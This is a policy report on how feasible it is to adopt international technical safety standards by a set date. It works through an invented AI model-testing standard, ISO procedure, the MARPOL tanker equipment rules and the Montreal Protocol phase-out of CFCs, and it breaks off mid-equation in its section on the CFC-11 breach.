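# International adoption of technical safety standards by a fixed date: how feasible it is

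## What adopting a standard by a date involves

A technical standard is a written specification for building, running or testing a product, process or organisation. Standards set the size of shipping containers and the way laboratories measure lead in drinking water. Many exist to make things fit together, while safety standards exist to prevent harm. It often matters that many countries or firms follow the same safety standard by a particular date, since a tanker without safety equipment can pollute any country's coast. How feasible this is depends a good deal on the time horizon, which is the time left until the standard has to be in use.

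In this report, adopting a standard means putting it into practice. Treaty lawyers use "adoption" for an earlier step. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for people who draft treaties, defines it as the moment when negotiators settle the wording, by consensus or by a vote, which can happen before any ship, bank or laboratory has changed anything.

### Who writes standards

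The best-known organisations that write international technical standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, and ITU is an intergovernmental organisation. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its World Development Report 2025, reports that ISO has produced 20,953 standards since 1947. The standards are voluntary until somebody with power over a territory or a market makes them compulsory.

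Treaty organisations also write standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes them for aircraft, and *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the International Atomic Energy Agency as another example. Regulators sometimes write standards together without a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, does this for bank capital. Engineers and firms also form their own groups. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write the internet's core protocols by "rough consensus" (broad agreement that need not be unanimous), on a budget of about $7 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, publishes technical reports that often work much like formal standards.

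Whether documents of that last kind count as standards depends on the definition. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses the ISO/IEC definition, under which a recognised body must approve the text by consensus. A wider definition that includes rules from any expert body fits the cases below better, because bank supervisors and AI companies mostly write their rules outside ISO.

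### Four dates

"They adopted the standard in 2029" can mean that in 2029 they agreed on the text, the text became legally binding, people put it into practice, or someone independent confirmed that they had. These events can be far apart in time.

Suppose a committee starts work in January 2027 on a standard for testing AI models before release. The standard would require developers to run a fixed set of trials on every new model to find out whether it can help an intruder break into a computer network, and to keep the results. Forty developers in eight countries are supposed to comply by 1 January 2031.

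The committee publishes the text in May 2029. Three of the eight countries make it binding from January 2030, and the other five take until 2032. At the deadline, 34 developers report that they run the trials. Some are in countries where no law yet requires the trials, and they run them because their customers ask. Inspectors finish checking the 34 in December 2031 and find that ten have a written procedure and a certificate but ran the trials only once, on one model. The other 24 had adopted the standard by the deadline, but nobody knew the number until eleven months later.

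The standard was agreed 28 months after January 2027, first became law after three years, reached its deadline after four and was verified after nearly five. A minister could announce success at the earliest of these points, but someone worried about intruders needs to know whether the standard is followed in practice, and can trust the answer only after the inspection.

The ten developers that have a certificate but run no regular tests show paper compliance, which means holding the required plan or certificate without following the practice it describes. This need not be fraud, since a small company may lack the staff to run the trials. The World Bank describes a similar problem for countries in the foreword to its report, warning that standards out of line with a country's capacity to comply lead to uneven enforcement and corruption. Verification also requires laboratories to run tests,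 certifiers to issue certificates, and accreditation bodies to check the certifiers. If a country lacks these at the deadline, even companies that adopted the practice on time will be confirmed late.

### How long a text takes to agree

ISO's procedure is the best documented, and it has just changed. ISO (2026) told its committees in a May 2026 letter that a single set of rules for ISO and IEC would apply from 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) sets out those rules stage by stage, and a project under them runs as follows.

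| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | Committee members comment, on successive drafts if necessary | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
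| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

Before a draft goes to a vote, the committee's chair must judge that there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. A determined objector has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. In both the enquiry and the approval vote, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

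Voting can take as little as 20 weeks in all if the experts already agree, so that the chair can skip the committee stage, and if the draft passes the enquiry vote without technical changes, so that it goes straight to publication. The rest of the time is spent writing and answering comments. A secretariat may take up to 16 weeks to prepare the text before the enquiry vote and up to 16 more after it. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, subject to one extension of up to 12 months. This limit replaces a choice of tracks, for which an older ISO planning sheet gave two years (accelerated) or three (default).

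Time that laboratories spend checking a method against each other's results does not count towards the limit. This exemption is directly relevant to the invented standard. The checking is hard to skip because a test is unreliable if it gives different results in different laboratories, so a testing standard can take longer than the limit suggests.

For standards that committees began in 2015 or later, the World Bank found average development times ranging from 2.0 years in food and agriculture to 3.2 years in security, safety and risk. The average for information technology was 2.3 years, the source of the 28 months in the example. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar range of 18 to 36 months. The World Bank averages probably understate the time needed somewhat, because they cover only published standards in data up to 2024 and leave out projects that were unfinished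 or abandoned.

Wide participation seems to add relatively little time. Each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days to publication, so twenty more countries would mean two more months. A secretariat in a high-income country is associated with publication three to four months sooner. These are correlations, and the average committee has no more than 17 countries in any sector, so it would be rash to apply the three-day figure to a negotiation among 150 governments.

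A committee that is short of time can also publish something less than a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development and needs one eight-week vote once the draft is ready. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, and a committee can produce one by adopting a text that an outside organisation has already published. A consortium of AI developers could in principle write the trials itself and give them to the committee.

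### Routes from text to practice

Companies adopt standards for plugs or file formats with little prompting, because incompatible products are hard to sell. Standards that limit harm to other people lack this incentive. As Roberts and Ziosi observe, their adoption typically depends on regulation, reputation or commercial pressure, and each of these has its own delays.

The most demanding way to adopt a standard is by treaty. Once negotiators have settled the text, each state decides whether to ratify it, or formally consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. The treaty binds the states that accepted it from the date it enters into force. Some agreements make that date depend on a threshold of acceptance. In one example from the United Nations handbook, the founding terms of the International Copper Study Group required acceptance by states with at least 80 per cent of the copper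 trade. This threshold protects willing states from being the only ones bound, but it also allows any state with more than a fifth of the trade to hold up all the others.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date. Governments know the dates in advance, but the method works only within an existing treaty whose parties have agreed to use it. The ship and port security code of 2004 used this method.

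Regulators can instead agree on a text and each write it into their own country's rules. No treaty has to enter into force, but each country legislates on its own schedule and has its own reasons to change a clause. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards but allow exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and in practice national rules diverge.

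A legislature can also make a voluntary standard mandatory by referring to it in a law, which avoids a parliamentary debate about engineering. The weak point is timing, because the law depends on a committee that the legislature does not run. If the committee is late, firms face a duty with no agreed way of meeting it. The European Union uses a softer variant, the harmonised standard, and presumes that firms following it comply with the law.

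Countries and companies can also make market access conditional on meeting a standard. A port can turn away ships without a certificate, and a government can refuse to buy untested software. This can work fast where there is a chokepoint, a small group of actors that others cannot do business without. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that customers can be a chokepoint for AI, since firms in every sector use the same general-purpose models and buying power is spread thin. In 2019, Cihon had a related worry that market forces do not drive the adoption of standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from any sale.

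Voluntary pledges don't need a legislature's approval, so firms can agree to them in weeks, but checking compliance takes longer. The G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. According to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, the framework through which companies report what they do to follow the code dates from 2025, two years later. Companies write these reports themselves, so any independent check would take longer still.

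Most cases combine several of these routes, and delays within the adopting organisation add to the time they take. The ICC says uptake of AI standards is slow because organisations have not heard of them, lack the technical expertise, or cannot tell what regulators want.

### Measuring success

Each case is judged on three measures. The share of adopters is the proportion of those supposed to adopt the standard who had done so by the deadline. Coverage is the proportion of the relevant activity that those adopters carry out, measured in ship tonnage, bank assets or use of AI models. Effect is whether the standard did what it was meant to do.

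The share of developers that adopt a standard can differ greatly from coverage, the share of AI model use that those developers account for. In the invented case, 24 of 40 developers, or 60 per cent, had adopted by the deadline. If the three largest developers, with 80 per cent of all use, were among the 16 that had not, and the other 13 had 5 per cent between them, coverage would be 15 per cent, and very little could be inferred about safety from the 60 per cent figure. If only the three largest had adopted, the share of adopters would have been 7.5 per cent and coverage 80 per cent.

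Neither number guarantees that the standard will have any effect. If the trials draw on a published list of intrusion techniques, developers may train their models to refuse help with those techniques and change nothing else. All forty could then adopt the standard honestly and on time, and an intruder could still get help by asking for a technique that isn't on the list.

Some of these measures are also harder to assess than others. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, partly because no public dataset records who adopts which standard. Their interviewees reported low uptake of international AI standards, with some exceptions. Treaties and port inspections leave better records. Effect is the hardest to establish, even with good records, because harm can fall for unrelated reasons. For example, break-ins might drop during the years of the new trials because companies had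 improved their network defences.

### The seven cases

The seven cases were chosen to differ in time allowed, enforcement and outcome. Governments had about eighteen months to prepare for the ship and port security code, while the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals ran over decades. Port inspectors can detain a ship, but the safety commitments of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) began as little more than the companies' word. Oil tanker equipment, bank capital and quantum-resistant encryption each combine the routes differently. In the seventh case, the European Union passed its AI Act before committees had written the standards it relies on. Some efforts met their dates, and others missed them by years.

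Comparing a range of cases like this helps identify what separates fast adoption from slow, but it cannot give a success rate, because the cases were not chosen at random and do not include standards that were abandoned in committee before anyone set a deadline.

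## Oil tanker equipment rules from 1978

An empty tanker rides too high in the water to sail safely, so it needs ballast. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the empty cargo tanks with sea water and used more to wash out the rest. Oil left on the tank walls mixed with the water, and they pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. The oil was only about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, but according to the political scientist Ronald Mitchell in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), this meant 400 tons on an average voyage and a million tons or more a year, about twice what accidents put into the sea.

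Captains did this because it was the cheapest way to get rid of the oil. The oil drifted onto beaches and killed seabirds, though scientists disagreed about how much lasting harm it did. Countries with large shipping industries had little interest in stopping the practice, and those whose beaches were polluted had little power over foreign ships. A 1954 treaty limited discharges, with poor results. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1976), states unwilling to enforce the treaty against their own ships mostly had not, while states trying to protect their coasts had found it largely unenforceable.

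### Two rules for the same oil

The successor treaty is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. Governments adopted it in 1973 and revised it by a Protocol in 1978, before it had taken effect. The combined text entered into force in October 1983. It addresses the ballast problem in two ways.

One way to reduce oil pollution is to limit what a tanker may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a captain may discharge only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit was originally 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, the total may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

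The cap on total discharge is by far the strictest limit. Mitchell's average tanker carries about 100,000 tons, so the cap allows it to discharge less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 it used to discharge. The per-mile limit alone would let the same ship discharge all 400 tons over roughly 7,700 miles, which is shorter than the voyage from northern Europe to the Persian Gulf around Africa.

Aircraft and naval patrols watch for breaches of the coastal and per-mile limits. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries can detect breaches of the cap, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue. When a patrol finds a tanker exceeding the per-mile limit on the high seas, the case goes to the courts of the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship.

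The other approach is to require equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only sea water, so ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of the crude oil they carry, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, the requirement covers tankers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight (carrying capacity) and above. The equipment a large tanker needs depends on when it was built.

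| Year of construction | Equipment required |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks |
| After 1982 | Both |

The dates in the table are earlier than 1983, when MARPOL took effect, so the treaty did not require an owner ordering a tanker in 1979 to fit the tanks. But a tanker lasts about 25 years, and this one would have spent most of its life under the new rule. When equipment lasts that long, a credible future obligation can change what people buy before it takes effect.

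Mitchell puts the cost of the tanks at $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage, with no economic return for owners, whereas careful handling of oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companers had helped to write the discharge limits and supported them. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule and accepted it largely to avert a costlier American proposal for double hulls. Based on cost and industry support, one would have expected the discharge limits to work better than the equipment rule.

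### Mitchell's comparison

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, treated the two rules as something close to a natural experiment. Studies of treaty compliance usually compare different treaties, so the countries, the industry and the decade all differ along with the rules. These two rules belonged to the same treaty system and applied to the same countries over the same period, and Mitchell judged that both gave the industry strong economic incentives to cheat. The design of the rules was therefore the most likely explanation for any large difference in compliance.

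Compliance with the equipment rule was far higher than with the discharge limits. Mitchell attributes the difference to four features of the equipment rule. It made violations easier to see, carried strong and credible sanctions, saved governments money by using existing institutions, and prevented violations instead of only deterring them.

The existing institutions matter most for anyone designing a standard. Shipyards build tankers to drawings. Classification societies, private bodies that set construction rules for ships, check the drawings and survey the finished vessel, and insurers want that survey before they cover a ship. A captain could pump oil overboard at night with only his crew's help, but an owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks would have needed a yard to build the ship, a society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. None of the three stood to gain much from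 helping, and all had a reputation to protect.

The paperwork was also hard to fake. Hong Kong's MARPOL legislation requires every oil tanker of 150 gross tonnage (a measure of volume) or more to carry a pollution-prevention certificate (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2016). An inspector can compare the certificate with the ship, and missing tanks are hard to hide. Discharge records are much easier to fake because they depend largely on the crew's honesty.

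Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports. MARPOL lets that country detain a tanker without the required equipment until the ship no longer threatens the marine environment. It can do this without the flag state's help, and the owner starts losing income the same day. By contrast, prosecuting a ship for illegal discharge could take months and end in a small fine, and the flag state might not prosecute at all.

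A companion article, *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell, 1994), describes the result as a structure that coerced compliance "by preventing most violations and deterring the rest". It was enough that some states wanted to act and had ports where they could do so, even if tanker operators did not care about clean seas.

### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison holds a lot constant, but the two rules regulate different behaviour. Fitting tanks is one decision per ship, made in a shipyard, while obeying a discharge limit is a new decision on every voyage. Mitchell later stressed this kind of difficulty in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006). He argued that an agreement may perform well because it is well designed or because it deals with an easy problem, and that the nature of the problem also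 influences which design negotiators choose. So the tanker result supports writing a standard as an equipment requirement where equipment can do the job, but it is much weaker evidence about practices that people must repeat every day.

American power is another possible explanation for the gap. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) traces how leadership on the issue passed from Britain, which had moderate commitment and influence, to the United States, which had much more of both. The equipment rule was the American project. Owners may have fitted the tanks because they expected trouble in American ports, in which case a similar rule without such a sponsor would have done worse. This probably explains part of the gap, but I doubt it explains all of it, since the United States could do far less about discharges despite having the same power and the same dirty beaches.

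Owners had less reason to avoid crude oil washing than the other equipment, because it leaves more oil to deliver and can pay for itself. Owners of tankers built before 1980 could choose it instead of segregated ballast tanks, and some would have adopted it without a treaty. The tanks earned the owner nothing. Ships built from 1980 onwards, which did not have this choice, are therefore a better test of whether a treaty can get owners to install equipment they would rather avoid.

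The strictest requirements applied only to new ships, and there were few of these at first. Between 1981 and 1990, the share of world tanker tonnage that was at least 15 years old rose from about 15 per cent to nearly 45 per cent, according to Maritime Reporter (1992). The strictest requirements therefore reached only part of the fleet in their first decade. A rule for new ships spreads only as owners replace old ones. If ships last 25 years and are replaced evenly, 40 per cent of the fleet complies after ten years. A slump in orders slows this further.

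Ships continued to pollute the sea with oil despite high compliance with the equipment rule. In a report for the OECD, Crist (2003) estimated that illegal routine discharges released as much oil each year as more than eight Exxon Valdez spills. The rule did not cover every source of oil. Segregated ballast tanks do not reduce oily water from engine rooms, for example, and that water remained subject to discharge limits.

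### How an equipment standard can tip

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that equipment standards can tip, meaning that once the share of adopters passes a tipping threshold, those still outside gain by joining. This is possible for tankers because ports can turn away ships that lack the equipment. The more countries do so, the more an owner loses by not having it, whatever the flag state's position.

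A simple version of the owner's decision is to adopt when

*s* × *V* > *C*

where *s* is the share of trade closed to non-compliant ships, *V* is the profit the owner expects from all trade over the rest of the ship's life, and *C* is the cost of the equipment. Take *C* as Mitchell's $5 million, leaving out the small extra cost per voyage. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a new tanker can expect $40 million in further profit, a middle-aged one $20 million and an old one $10 million. Their owners adopt once the closed share passes 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent respectively.

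If countries with 10 per cent of the trade close their ports, nobody adopts the equipment, and those countries make their own imports harder to ship. Suppose instead that one large importer with 20 per cent of the trade closes its ports.

| Event | Share of trade closed | Ships worth equipping |
|---|---|---|
| A large importer acts alone | 20% | New |
| A group of neighbours follows | 35% | New and middle-aged |
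| Most other importers follow | 60% | All |

A country that bans non-compliant tankers while there are few compliant ones risks a shortage of ships. Once owners have equipped the new tankers, this risk is much smaller, so the other importers follow. Discharge limits do not spread this way. A port cannot reliably see what a ship did in mid-ocean, so one captain's restraint gives the next captain no reason to follow.

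The condition overstates the pressure on owners because a ship shut out of one country can work elsewhere. The National Academies' *Methodology for Determining the International Tanker Supply* makes this point about the later American ban on single-hull tankers, which left them free to trade with other nations. If an owner can recover half of the lost profit on other routes, the thresholds in the example double to 25, 50 and 100 per cent. No owner would then equip a ship if the large importer acted alone, and the old ships would never be worth equipping while any port still admitted them without the equipment. Tipping needs either a very large first mover or several countries acting together, and old equipment may need a fixed retirement date in any case.

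### Double hulls and the shortened deadline

Proposals to require double hulls, which shipping states had resisted in 1978, returned after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A double hull puts a second steel skin between the cargo and the sea, so a minor collision or grounding does not necessarily spill oil. Segregated ballast tanks, by contrast, address routine dumping of oil.

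The United States acted first. Its Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a schedule for retiring tankers without double hulls and barred the last of them from US waters by 2015. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (National Research Council, 1998) gives the schedule by tanker size and age. Owners could leave the American market. The same law also required shipowners to prove they could pay for a spill. An official of the tanker owners' association Intertanko, discussing that rule in the Oil & Gas Journal article *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule*, said more owners had been prepared to keep trading there than the association had expected. The National Academies found that US oil imports by water rose 19 per cent between 1990 and 1994. This fits the tipping argument, but it is a weak test because most single-hull tankers could still enter American ports in those years.

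The international rule followed in 1992, as an amendment to MARPOL. According to the National Academies, new and converted tankers had to have double hulls from 1 January 1994. Ireland's *Sea Pollution (Prevention of Oil Pollution) Regulations 2007* separate old ships from new by whether they were delivered before 6 July 1996, which allowed for ships already on order. For existing ships, the rule covered crude oil tankers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight or more and product carriers of 30,000 or more. Those not built to the 1978 Protocol's requirements needed double sides and a double bottom at the age of 25, according to notes in a University of Oregon treaty database. The same amendments halved the discharge limit for tankers to 30 litres per mile.

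An age limit spreads the cost over time, because ships reach it in different years, and the cost falls on the ships with the least working life left. The limit also began to affect ships fairly soon. According to a European Commission report cited in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*, 29 per cent of the world's tankers were more than 20 years old in 1991, all of which would have passed 25 by 1996.

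By the usual account, single-hull tankers that already met the 1978 Protocol could sail until they were 30, so one delivered in 1995 had until 2025. Two single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil were then lost: the Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002. Governments brought the phase-out forward after each spill. The end dates usually given are 2015 after the Erika and 2010 after the Prestige, with some leeway for individual states to let ships run longer. Under the 2010 date, the tanker delivered in 1995 could sail for 15 years instead of 30.

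Governments could cut the schedule this far because they already had a technical text and shipyards had been building double hulls for years. Changing the dates also required no new treaty, since MARPOL's technical rules change by tacit acceptance. The remaining difficulty was mostly cost. The National Academies had expected replacing existing tankers to be the most expensive part of the double-hull rules, and retiring them earlier brings that expense forward. Shipyard capacity also limits the schedule, because if owners scrap single-hull ships faster than yards can replace them, there are too few tankers to carry the oil.

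Owners who had already paid for double hulls also had reason to welcome an earlier deadline, since they would face fewer competitors once the single-hull ships left. No such group exists before anyone has adopted a standard, which makes the second half of a phase-out easier to shorten than the first. The tanker record fits that pattern. Governments took fourteen years to get from the American double-hull proposal of 1978 to an international rule, and they acted only after a major spill. Once double-hull ships were in service, two more spills were enough for governments to bring the final deadline forward by about fifteen years.

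## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals from 1987

Governments also brought forward the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals twice in five years. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine in them destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that gave up CFCs on its own would still be harmed by other countries' emissions.

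The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the first warning about ozone-depleting chemicals in 1974. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to protect the ozone layer but set no limit on any chemical. The same year, British scientists reported a hole in the layer that formed over Antarctica every spring. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987. Most of the dates below appear in the *Ozone Timeline* of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves both treaties.

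| Event | Date | Time from the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree the Vienna Convention | 22 March 1985 | 2 years 6 months before |
| Governments agree the Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | |
| The Protocol enters into force | 1 January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| London meeting sets an end date for CFCs | 29 June 1990 | 2 years 9 months |
| Copenhagen meeting brings it forward | 25 November 1992 | 5 years 2 months |
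| End date for CFCs in developed countries | 1 January 1996 | 8 years 3 months |
| Ratification becomes universal, with 196 parties | 16 September 2009 | 22 years |
| End date for CFCs in developing countries | 1 January 2010 | 22 years 3 months |

Governments took 30 months to move from a convention without limits to a protocol that set them, and 15 more to make the limits binding. People who cite the ozone treaties as proof that the world can act fast usually have these steps in mind. But the protocol came 13 years after the first warning and 22 years before the end date for CFCs in developing countries.

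### A modest text with a threshold

The original Montreal Protocol required much less than a phase-out. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are firefighting gases. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The protocol included elimination only as an "ultimate objective", without a date.

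Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments could measure it at factories and borders without counting the refrigerators that contained the chemicals. Each chemical is weighted by how much it harms the ozone layer compared with CFC-11, a gas used in foam. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes count as 80. The limits applied to the weighted total for all five CFCs, so a country could start with whichever was cheapest to replace.

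The Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The threshold worked like the copper agreement's, except that here states could hold up the rest only if they accounted for more than a third of consumption. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. By the end of the year 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified. The fixed date seems to have hurried the fourteen that filed their ratifications after 15 December. Eight of them filed on a single day, when the Community and several of its members acted together.

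Those thirty were only 15 per cent of the 196 parties the Protocol had by 2009, but they accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption, so the remaining countries' slow ratification did less harm than one might assume from the 22-year figure.

Weak obligations evidently don't guarantee quick ratification. The Vienna Convention required almost nothing of its parties, yet it took three and a half years to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until the Convention had, in September 1988.

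### Tightening without ratification

Governments strengthened the Protocol mostly through adjustments, which change the size or date of cuts for chemicals it already lists. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

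The Protocol's adjustment procedure is stronger than the tacit acceptance used for tankers, under which a state can escape an amendment by objecting in time. A state that loses a vote on an adjustment can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), developing countries got more protection in 1990, when governments began requiring that an adjustment also win a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones, which lets either group block it.

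The first two adjustments accounted for most of the acceleration of the CFC phase-out. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) set an end date of 2000 and scheduled another meeting of governments in 1992 with the aim of going faster. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) then moved the date to 1996. The table shows how much of its 1986 consumption a developed country could still use under each schedule.

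| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100%, then 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original 1987 text, a developed country could have used a total of 5.25 times its 1986 consumption of CFCs between 1993 and the end of 1999. The London schedule cut this to 3.45 times, even though it dropped the reduction due in 1993, and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to 1.5 times. Together, the two adjustments reduced the original allowance by about 70 per cent, leaving aside the exemptions.

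The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to a treaty compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission. Adding chemicals to the Protocol required an amendment, which the same meeting agreed but states had to ratify in the ordinary way. The amendment entered into force after 25 months and bound only the parties that had ratified it, of which there were 65 by July 1993. Later amendments were also ratified slowly. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* (2009) records 160 ratifications of the 1999 Beijing amendment ten years after governments agreed it, when 196 parties had ratified the Protocol itself.

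The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which governments agreed adjustments, the latest in 2018. The adjustment procedure is most useful where a committee can express the standard as a quantity and a date. It saved no time when governments wanted to regulate a new chemical.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country that stayed out of the Protocol could in principle have kept making CFCs and taken over the export markets that others gave up. The Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. They then had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not export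 the chemicals to non-parties.

Until 1993, developed countries could subtract all their exports when they calculated consumption, but after that they could subtract only exports to other parties. Suppose a country produced 150 units in 1986, exported 50 and consumed 100. Under the original 20 per cent cut, it could produce 120 units and consume 80. If it produced 120 and exported 40 to other parties, its consumption would be 80, which is within the limit. If it exported those 40 to non-parties instead, its consumption would count as 120 and it would be in breach.

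Each country that joined the treaty therefore left those outside it with fewer customers and suppliers, just as closed ports can push tanker owners towards new equipment. A non-party could avoid the import bans if it supplied data showing that it kept to the limits and a meeting of the parties found that it did. Waiting brought no advantage, since a late joiner immediately had to meet the obligations that already applied to the others. Timor-Leste, whose ratification made membership universal in 2009, became bound on 16 December that year, two weeks before the CFC end date for developing countries. A UNEP Ozone Secretariat decision asked the other parties to help it.

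### Later deadlines and money for developing countries

Under the 1987 text, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years. Its consumption could grow in the meantime, as long as it stayed below that figure. The cuts would then start from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

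This made the treaty easier to join, but it also rewarded growth in CFC use, because a country that used more in the mid-1990s would start its cuts from a higher level. Brazil, with about 160 million people, could have used 48,000 tonnes a year under the cap. Its actual consumption rose from about 8,500 weighted tonnes in 1990 to 10,900 in 1995, according to United Nations data reproduced in IndexMundi's *Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*. It is unclear whether the baseline rule caused any of this increase, since people buy more refrigerators anyway as an economy grows.

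The London meeting set an end date of 2000 for CFCs in developed countries and gave developing countries until 2010. The Copenhagen meeting moved the developed countries' date forward to 1996 but left the other unchanged, so the gap widened from ten years to fourteen. Factories in developed countries could still make CFCs after 1996, up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, to supply developing countries.

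The other inducement was money. The 1987 text promised only to "facilitate" aid. In London, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries cover developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on new machinery to comply and would otherwise have spent $500,000 on routine replacements, the incremental cost is $1.5 million. The Fund began work on an interim basis in 1991. Governments also added a sentence to the Protocol's preamble noting that the amount of money required was predictable, which probably made the funding easier to request.

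The absence of China and India mattered most, because their consumption could have grown enough to cancel the cuts elsewhere. Neither country appears in the list of signatures and ratifications that the British government printed in March 1990. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the Fund was created and before the 1993 trade rules applied. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but both countries could also foresee the trade restrictions, so the timing alone cannot separate the two effects.

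### Consumption against the deadlines

World CFC consumption fell by more than 95 per cent from its peak, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The European Environment Agency's *Production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances* reports that the agency's 33 member countries consumed about 420,000 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year when the Protocol took effect, and close to zero by 2002.

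That series is only a rough test of the 1996 deadline, because it includes chemicals with later phase-out dates. Most developed countries are generally thought to have met the deadline for CFCs. The usual histories name Russia and several other former Soviet states as exceptions, with Russian factories closing only around 2000. Developed countries also kept exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were essential, so the target of zero still allowed small amounts.

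Governments of developing countries reported that CFC production had ended by 2010 except for permitted uses such as feedstock, where a factory turns the CFC into another chemical. Much of Brazil's extra time passed before its consumption began to fall. Consumption was still 11,600 tonnes in 1999, higher than at the start of the decade, and then fell by 72 per cent in four years. Industry may have spent the earlier years planning and raising money. Brazil's example is not enough to conclude that other developing countries could have finished sooner.

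Even a standard that everyone adopts on time can take decades to have its full effect. The ozone layer responds slowly because the gases already in the air take decades to break down. The 2014 scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition by the middle of this century.

### The CFC-11 breach

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although nobody was supposed to be making it for foam any more. They could tell from the amount of gas in the air. Yearly emissions follow from a simple balance:

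*E* = Δ*M* + *M*/*τ*

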